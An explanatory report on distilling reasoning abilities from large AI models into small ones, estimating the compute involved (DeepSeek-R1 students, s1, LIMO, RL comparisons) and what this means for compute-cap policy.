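# Distilling frontier AI capabilities into small models with modest compute

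## What distillation is and how its computing cost is counted

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is normally larger and cost far more to develop. The student gains part of the teacher's skill at a small fraction of that cost. AI companies routinely use distillation to make cheap versions of their own models. Outsiders can use it too, so it matters to any plan to restrain AI by restricting computing power.

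### Models and how companies train them

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token in a sample of English, so a printed page of 2,000 characters is about 500 tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. The numbers in this calculation that training adjusts are the model's parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model.

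Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the 37 billion, but the hardware must still hold all 671 billion in memory.

Training runs in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses the most compute. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Beam, an open-weight model described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), trained on 23.8 trillion. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant.

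Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller set of example questions with answers, adjusting the parameters to make each token of the example answers more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes several attempts at a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3 largely in this way (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It sampled 16 attempts per question, checking mathematical answers against the known result and code against test cases. RL takes a lot of compute partly because the model has to write out every attempt before it can learn from it.

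A reasoning model such as R1 writes out its reasoning at length before answering. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. DeepSeek published a trace for a contest problem that asks for which n a certain minimum sum is a whole number. The trace starts with a geometric picture, moves to calculus, reaches √(n⁴ + 289), and then breaks off: "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". The model then rechecks its steps, factors the equation, and arrives at n = 12. On 366 problems from 2024 contests, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long trace, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

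Traces are text, so another model can train on them. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists distillation among the main routes to small models that reason well, along with RL and other compression methods.

### Where the idea came from

Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could learn what a large collection of models had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea at Google in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and named it distillation. They started from the observation that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information. Vinyals explained in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* that ordinary training penalised confusing a dog with a fox as heavily as confusing it with a pizza. Shown a dog, a good teacher model gives "fox" a higher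 probability than "pizza", and the student model trains on these probabilities, called "soft targets".

The difficulty is that a good teacher is nearly certain of its answers, so the informative probabilities are tiny. For a handwritten 2, it might give 10⁻⁶ to "3" and 10⁻⁹ to "7", too little to affect the student's training. Hinton and his co-authors softened the probabilities with a temperature T:

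q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the network's raw score for class i, and T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. At T = 20, the probabilities for "2", "3" and "7" in the example are in a ratio of roughly 1 : 0.5 : 0.35, so those for "3" and "7" are large enough for the student to learn from.

On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 test errors. A smaller student network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher assigned to that digit on images of other digits. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised a single bias term, which they tuned on the test set.

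This method needs the teacher's probabilities, but *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) showed that for machine translation the teacher's text can be enough. Kim and Rush trained a large teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and trained a smaller student on those translations as though they were the original data. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. This is a little surprising, because the translations carried only a small part of what the teacher had learned. Between German and English, the teacher's chosen translation held on average only 1.3% of the probability that the teacher spread over all possible translations.

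The last step of Kim and Rush's recipe is ordinary SFT, and most recent distillation of reasoning models follows the same pattern, with reasoning traces in place of translations. According to Quanta Magazine, distillation in the original sense requires access to the teacher's inner workings, which the owner of a closed model does not give. SFT requires only the teacher's answers, so anyone who can query a closed model can use it as a teacher. "Distillation" now refers to both practices, and to a later one in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token.

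### Two rules for counting compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimate that most people still use. Running a model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, hence 4 more. This gives two rules of thumb:

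- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Generation FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

For a mixture-of-experts model, the training rule also uses only the active parameters. Tokens count every time the model trains on them, so three passes over the same data take three times as much compute as one.

Both rules omit the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. With the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Kaplan's fuller formula adds about 8% to the estimate for texts of 5,000 tokens and about 50% for texts of 32,000, a length that some reasoning traces reach. Some versions of the rule also ignore the table that links tokens to the model's internal numbers. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), this can systematically bias estimates for small models. The table makes up about 7% of the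 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about 0.5% of the largest Llama 3. Neither error matters much for questions about compute caps, because the runs in dispute differ by factors of thousands.

To turn FLOP into time, one needs the speed of a chip. The usual reference is the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. NVIDIA, its maker, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but that figure assumes a shortcut for networks with many zeros in them. Without the shortcut the peak is half as high, about 10¹⁵ per second. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. Meta got 38–43% of it on 8,000 to 16,000 H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a much smaller project with 128 of them, reached 56%. At 40%, and with 86,400 seconds in a day:

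1 H100-day ≈ 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Suppose a teacher the size of R1 writes a billion tokens of traces, and a student with 7 billion parameters trains on them once. The table compares this with the pretraining of three large models. The day counts are converted for comparison, regardless of which chips each company used.

| Run | Calculation | FLOP | H100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trains on the traces | 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
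| Teacher writes the traces | 2 × 37 billion × 1 billion | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 95,000 |
| Beam pretraining | 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 97,000 |
| Llama 3 405B pretraining | Meta's stated budget | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,100,000 |

Generating the teacher's text takes more compute than training the student. In practice the difference in chip time is even larger, because chips usually run well below 40% of their peak speed when they generate text one token at a time. But pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 28,000 times as much compute as both steps together.

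### What the tests measure

Developers of distilled models mostly report results on the same few tests. One is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. The 2024 set has 30 problems (*Step-KTO*, 2025), so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. To reduce the role of luck, DeepSeek had its models answer each question 64 times and reported the average share of correct answers, known as pass@1. Averaging evens out variation between attempts, but 30 problems is still a small sample.

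MATH-500 is easier. OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced it as a random sample of 500 problems from the test set of a larger collection of competition mathematics. R1 already scored 97.3% on it, so differences between good models' scores mean little.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), questions were included only if both expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts failed. On the full set of 448 questions from which these come, experts with or near a PhD in the field scored 65%, while the non-experts scored 34% with over half an hour per question and free use of the web. This test requires more specialist knowledge than the mathematical ones do.

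Two tests cover programming contests. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps collecting new problems from three contest sites, so testers can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. The second test uses Codeforces, one of those sites, which rates competitors much as chess does. Testers run a model on past contests and work out the rating it would have earned. R1's rating was 2029, higher than 96.3% of human participants.

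Any of these scores can be too high if the training data included test questions. DeepSeek deleted training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrased questions and that results on tests from before 2024 may be affected. A distilled student can be contaminated through both its base model's pretraining data and its teacher's training data.

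Most published scores for distilled reasoning models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far below what frontier AI can do now. They are still useful for comparing a student with its base model and its teacher on the same test, which shows how much of the teacher's ability the student gained.

### Why distillation is a problem for compute caps

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the FLOP used to train a model, or on the size of a computing cluster. It restricts large training runs, which are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in one place. Distillation is a small training run that relies on earlier large ones, which trained the teacher and pretrained the student's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* calls distillation economical and effective, but says that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. A cap could therefore stop frontier models from advancing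 while the abilities they already have continue to spread to models trained with little compute. Whether the cap would still serve its purpose depends on how capable the distilled models become and what their developers would still need to get from others.

In this report, a small model has at most about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which just fits in the memory of two H100s. Modest compute means up to about 10²² FLOP for the whole distillation, including generating the teacher's text. That is about 290 H100-days, or five weeks on a server with eight H100s. Both limits are round figures, and changing either by a factor of two would not affect the conclusions.

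A hidden programme is a group that trains models without the knowledge of whoever enforces the cap. It has at most a few dozen chips and does no pretraining of its own. It has the same access as any member of the public, so it can download open-weight models and published data, and pay to use commercial models.

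## DeepSeek-R1's six distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made these by training models from Alibaba and Meta on reasoning traces from R1's development. Because DeepSeek also published the recipe, the size of the dataset and a comparison with RL, the six models show fairly precisely what distillation adds to a small model and what it requires.

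### The recipe

DeepSeek trained the small models on data it had first assembled to train R1. R1 started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran a first stage of RL, which produced an intermediate checkpoint called Dev2. The section of *DeepSeek-R1* on the data states that the reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after the first RL stage, so the small models' teacher was Dev2, which was weaker than the finished R1. Another passage in the paper loosely describes the data as generated with R1.

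Dev2 wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, which is called rejection sampling. When fixed rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs, because they were hard to read. This left about 627,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 178,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

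The finished dataset has 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.31 billion tokens in total. Mathematics accounts for 56% of the tokens and code for 36%. A separate category for science and engineering makes up about 1%.

DeepSeek then trained each small model with SFT on the whole dataset for two or three epochs. It skipped RL, which it expected to raise the scores substantially, because it wanted to show what distillation achieves alone.

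The six student models had different training before distillation. Four came from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family, and the two smallest of these started from versions specialised in mathematics. The other two came from Meta's Llama 3 family, and Meta had already fine-tuned the 70B model to follow instructions.

### How close the students came to their teacher

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
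|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
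| Dev2, which wrote the traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| Dev3, DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on the same data | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The 32B student came within 1.4 points of Dev2 on AIME and matched its Codeforces rating. Most of R1's remaining lead in programming contests came from a second stage of RL, which DeepSeek ran after collecting the students' training data.

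Dev3, an intermediate model on the way to R1, is in effect a seventh student, because DeepSeek made it by training DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same 804,745 samples. It scored 5.5 points higher than the 32B student on AIME and 9.1 points higher on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. These differences come mainly from the base model. The contrast between mathematics and knowledge is sharper in the smallest student, which easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The dataset contained so little science that it was unlikely to make up for what a small base model does not know.

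Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, measured the base model Qwen2.5-32B, before distillation, at 16.8% on AIME 2024 and 34.9% on GPQA Diamond. By these figures, distillation closed almost nine tenths of the gap to R1 on AIME and about three quarters on GPQA Diamond. These fractions are rough because the two teams used different test settings and a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt.

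Later tests make it unlikely that the students had merely memorised contest questions. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the 7B student scored 43.1% on AIME 2026, whose problems did not exist when DeepSeek trained the model. The student scored 46.5% on AIME 2024, nine points below DeepSeek's own figure. The student's base model solved almost nothing on either test.

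### What the training cost

DeepSeek's table of training costs leaves out the students, but the size of the dataset is enough for an estimate. For the 32B student, which has 32.5 billion parameters:

6 × 32.5 billion × 4.31 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one pass over the data

Two to three passes take 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 49 to 73 H100-days, which is three to five days on sixteen H100s. Training all the parameters of a model this size realistically requires at least two servers with eight chips each. The usual method keeps about 16 bytes in memory per parameter, or 520 gigabytes here, and the calculation itself needs more.

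The estimate assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, that the published average length covers each whole sample, and that the first run succeeds. It also leaves out the extra computation for long texts, which would add several per cent here. A team without DeepSeek's experience should expect some failed runs, so doubling the figure would be prudent.

Training the 32B student would cost $2,300 to $3,500 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. By the same calculation, the 1.5B student would take two to three H100-days. Even the 70B student would need about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its base model into R1, including 5,000 to create the data, compared with about 1,200 to 1,750 for the 32B student. These figures exclude pretraining the base models, which took far more compute.

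### The same base model trained by RL alone

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do equally well by learning to reason by itself, as R1 largely had. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32B student, by RL on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The resulting model scored far below the distilled model on every test except the easier MATH-500.

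| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL also took more compute. Over 10,000 steps, the model generated more than five million attempts. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly three times as much as the distillation. This comparison leaves out the compute used to develop the teacher, but someone who downloads a finished teacher doesn't need that compute.

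Part of the gap reflects the quality of DeepSeek's RL. *DAPO* (2025) reports 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model in half as many steps, after several changes to an algorithm that otherwise reached only 30%. RL on this model can therefore exceed DeepSeek's 47.0%, but 50% is still far below the distilled model's 72.6%.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with much less data. They had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then trained Qwen2.5-32B on all the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. The resulting model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. Three models that other groups had trained from the same base with RL scored 50.6%, 41.9% and 27.3% in the same test, although they had used 8,000 to 57,000 questions. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled model beat the best RL model by only 2.3 points.

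Distillation's advantage over RL is sometimes small. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result with one from Mistral, which tried both methods on a 24B model. Averaged over each company's tests, the distilled model scored 13.1 points higher than the RL model at DeepSeek and 1.8 points higher at Mistral. The size of the advantage probably depends on the teacher, the amount of data and the skill of the people running the RL.

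### Why the teacher's traces helped more

RL can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, compares the attempts at a question with one another. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. At 1%, the chance falls to 15%. A weak model therefore learns little from hard problems, even though they are the most instructive. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gives this as a reason distillation works better for small models: a teacher's trace contains the right answer from the start, even if the student was unlikely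 to find it. The student also learns from every token of the trace, whereas DeepSeek's RL for mathematics based rewards mainly on the final answer.

DeepSeek's early failures fit this explanation. Its first attempts at RL, on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But size was not the only obstacle. Another 7B model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math, later scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Alibaba had released the base model before the first reasoning models appeared, so it cannot have learned long reasoning from their traces. Its specialised mathematical training had probably given it more ability for RL to build on.

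A second explanation is that the models reason differently. Hu and colleagues counted words in the answers and found that their distilled model, like R1, often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The base model and the RL models hardly ever did, and mostly followed a fixed plan step by step. RL seemed to do little to strengthen habits that were rare in the base model. The distilled model also wrote more, averaging 13,975 tokens per AIME 2024 problem against 7,916 for the best RL model and 1,148 for the base model. When the researchers blocked the words associated with this style, its score fell but remained comparable. It still expressed doubt or changed course in other ways, so it had apparently learned more than the wording.

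*ReJump* (2025), which maps the structure of reasoning traces, also found that in most of its comparisons the distilled models reasoned more like their teacher than like their base model. Their individual solutions were correct less often than the base model's, but they tried more solutions, with more variety, and reached better final answers.

Researchers still dispute whether such training adds ability or only brings out what was already there. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), base models catch up with reasoning models when both are allowed many attempts, which suggests that the ability was latent. Hu and colleagues found mixed results. On a hard contest from February 2025, the weakest RL model solved 9.3% of the problems within eight attempts and its base model solved 10.0%, so RL had mainly made existing successes more frequent. The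 distilled model solved 65.0%. Eight attempts are too few to settle the matter, but an ability that appears only after hundreds of attempts is of little use to someone with limited computing power.

### RL after distillation

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) supports DeepSeek's caveat that going further may require larger-scale RL as well as stronger base models. SFT on a teacher's traces brought NVIDIA's largest model close to R1 but not past it. Only RL took the model further, to the best GPQA result of any open model at the time.

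Many groups have since added the RL stage that DeepSeek left out, at first with uneven results. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several models trained with RL from the 1.5B student. Most were not significantly better than the student, and only one, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across the tests. *Light-R1* (2025) reports difficulty getting a recipe that worked at 1.5B to work at 14B.

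*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, used RL to achieve clear gains at 7B and 14B. The follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), reports that the 7B gain over DeepSeek's student was 13.5 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025. It also applied the same RL to a better distilled model and got a better final result. Distillation followed by RL is now common practice, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). That survey also reports that some methods seemed to beat this sequence only because of bugs in the training software.

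RL can take a student past its teacher, though the clearest case so far is in programming contests. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, a newer Alibaba base model, on traces from R1 and its improved version, R1-0528. They then applied RL to one field at a time.

| Test | 14B student after SFT | After RL | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
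| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |

RL added 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench but only 1.3 on GPQA Diamond, where the student remained far behind. The project was also much larger than DeepSeek's distillation. Its SFT data included about eight million samples in mathematics, code and science. If these averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them and training the student on them took about 10²² FLOP, not counting RL.

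Smaller budgets have also produced strong specialist models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which beat the original R1 on AIME 2025 after SFT and RL that cost under $8,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that budget buys at most 4,000 GPU-hours, or about ten days on 16 GPUs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, extended the recipe at the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on traces from strong teachers and applied RL in mathematics, code and science. The model scored 91.4% on AIME 2025, against 87.5% for R1-0528. It also wrote four separate solutions to each of 32 problems from programming contests held in April and May 2026, and 123 of the 128 submissions passed every test, one more than for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Because Xu and colleagues do not name the teachers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the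 model surpassed them. On GPQA Diamond it scored 70.2%, about 11 points below R1-0528, and the researchers suggest that reasoning fits into a small model much more easily than broad knowledge does.

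## Reasoning models trained on about a thousand examples

DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples. Within weeks, other groups achieved much of the same improvement in competition mathematics with about a thousand. Training on so little text takes a few GPU-hours, far too little to trigger a compute cap. A thousand examples also seem too few to teach a model mathematics, so the results raised the question of where the ability comes from.

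### s1: 1,000 examples and seven GPU-hours

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics, with some olympiad science, crosswords and doctoral exams in probability. They then sent the questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed reasoning model whose public interface returned the reasoning trace as well as the answer.

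The team then cut the collection to 1,000 examples. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. To keep only difficult questions, they discarded any that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could answer, which left 24,496. For diversity, they sorted these by subject, then repeatedly picked a random subject and a question within it, favouring questions with long traces. They took 384 of the final examples directly from sources they trusted.

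The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of text. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-following version of the base model DeepSeek used for its 32B student. Five passes over the data took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which costs $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

6 × 32.5 billion × 4.7 million × 5 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

DeepSeek's 32B student took about 400 to 500 times as much compute to train as s1. The estimate for s1 excludes the compute used by the teacher, which wrote about 210 million tokens of reasoning for the full collection. A teacher of R1's size would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write them, which is more than three times the compute used to train s1 but less than one H100-day at 40% of peak speed.

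| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | – | 60.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. A reasoning model ends its trace by writing a special marker and then gives its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this marker early, so the model has to answer with what it has. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues, often by checking its work. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question and found the third.

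The gains levelled off after about six forced continuations, and too many of them sent the model into repetitive loops. On AIME 2024, the improvement from 50.0% to 56.7% represents only two more problems solved out of 30.

A better teacher helped more. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. The new student, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 it scored 50.0%, compared with 26.7% for s1. Budget forcing did not raise s1.1's score on either contest.

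### How much the choice of examples matters

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that the small dataset worked because its examples were carefully selected. When trained on a thousand examples drawn at random from their collection, the student scored only 36.7% on AIME 2024. When trained on a thousand spread evenly across subjects, regardless of difficulty, it scored 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score to 53.3% but took 394 GPU-hours.

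The 95% confidence interval for training on the full dataset runs from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than training on the selected thousand, so the other 58,000 examples could have been useless or quite valuable. The random thousand looks clearly worse than the selected thousand on AIME, but on GPQA Diamond the interval runs from 12.6 points worse to 2.5 points better.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) took selection further. They started from tens of millions of mathematics problems and kept 817 that even R1 and other strong models often failed to solve. They gathered solutions from human experts and several models, reviewed them together, and kept those that explained the hard steps at length and often checked intermediate results. Training on these problems and solutions raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to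 94.8% on MATH-500. The model also improved on exams in Chinese, although the training data contained no Chinese problems.

The same model scored only 50.2% on AIME 2024 after training on 114,000 R1 traces from OpenThoughts, a public data project that Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenThoughts*. In a separate run, training it on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of ordinary worked solutions, lowered its score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

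Other experiments suggest that such careful selection is unnecessary. Hu and colleagues did no selection. They trained a student on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems, and it scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, slightly higher than LIMO. Training took less than three hours on at most 16 A800s, an older NVIDIA chip. Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, compared LIMO's data with 1,000 barely filtered OpenThoughts examples. Training on the OpenThoughts examples gave slightly better results on AIME 2024 (63.7% against 61.0%) and a score 10 points higher on AIME 2025. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, found a difference of only about one point between a carefully constructed set and a random one.

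These results can be reconciled because the studies used different kinds of random examples. Those in *s1* included easy questions and short traces from a weaker teacher, while those in the later studies were mostly long traces from strong reasoning models on mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues also got worse results when they used the shortest traces or traces from Gemini. Long traces from a strong teacher seem to be most of what the recipe needs, and a hidden programme could obtain them without much expertise in selecting data.

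### Structure matters more than content

Only 53.6% of the reasoning traces in the *s1* training data had correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged the training data in different ways to find out what the student learns from a trace. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each damaged version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

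| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final worked solution | 49.5 |
| Unrelated steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

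A student model could learn from traces containing statements like "1 + 1 = 3", as long as the reasoning still went from attempt to check to correction in a sensible order. Shuffling the steps removed nearly all the benefit. Training on only the final worked solution made the model worse, so the training data apparently needs to include the failed attempts and corrections.

Structure and content can't be cleanly separated, since a shuffled step may rely on a result that appears only later. Content also matters in the extreme case, as the collapse with fully random digits shows. But individual words are not essential. When Hu and colleagues blocked their student model from writing "wait" or "alternatively", it sometimes expressed the same doubts in Chinese.

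Li and colleagues also tried LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, here under 5% of the total. It worked about as well as training the whole model. LoRA usually does worse than full training when a model must learn new knowledge, so this too suggests that the student was learning a way of working rather than new knowledge. LoRA also needs much less memory, which lowers the hardware requirement.

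### The case for elicitation

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning during pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues generalize this idea, hypothesizing that the number of examples a model needs depends less on how hard the task is than on how much relevant knowledge pretraining has supplied and how well the examples show the model how to use it. This is elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has rather than adding a new one.

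If elicitation explains the gains, the subject of the traces should matter little. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from one branch of mathematics at a time, such as algebra or geometry. On medium-difficulty AIME problems, 500 to 1,000 R1 traces raised accuracy from about 10% to about 90%, whichever branch they came from.

More striking evidence comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, from Alibaba's next model family, on about 20,000 Countdown traces and nothing else. Its score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond, though the game contains no science. The traces can hardly have taught it the mathematics and physics in these tests.

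As expected, the starting model also matters a great deal. The Countdown traces raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, only from 1.7% to 2.3%. LIMO's 817 examples brought an older Qwen model of the same size to just 10.0%.

### What more data adds

If training only elicited abilities the student already had, extra examples would also soon stop helping. That happens on problems of medium difficulty, but extra examples keep helping on harder problems and with smaller students.

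Sky-T1, a 32B reasoning model from the Berkeley group that produced Li and colleagues' paper, was trained on 17,000 reasoning traces from QwQ and scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* followed nearly the same procedure with R1 as the teacher. R1 generated the traces within an hour and a half, and the 32B student scored 63.3%. In Bespoke Labs' own tests, DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 47 times as many examples, scored 66.7%. The gap was wider on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, where Bespoke Labs' model scored 26.2% and DeepSeek's scored 38.2%.

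For 7B models, the amount of data seemed to matter much more. A 7B student trained on Bespoke Labs' 17,000 examples scored only 20.0% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's 7B student scored 43.3% in the same tests, partly because it started from a model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The Sky-T1 team had seen little or no improvement at 7B and 14B with its own data.

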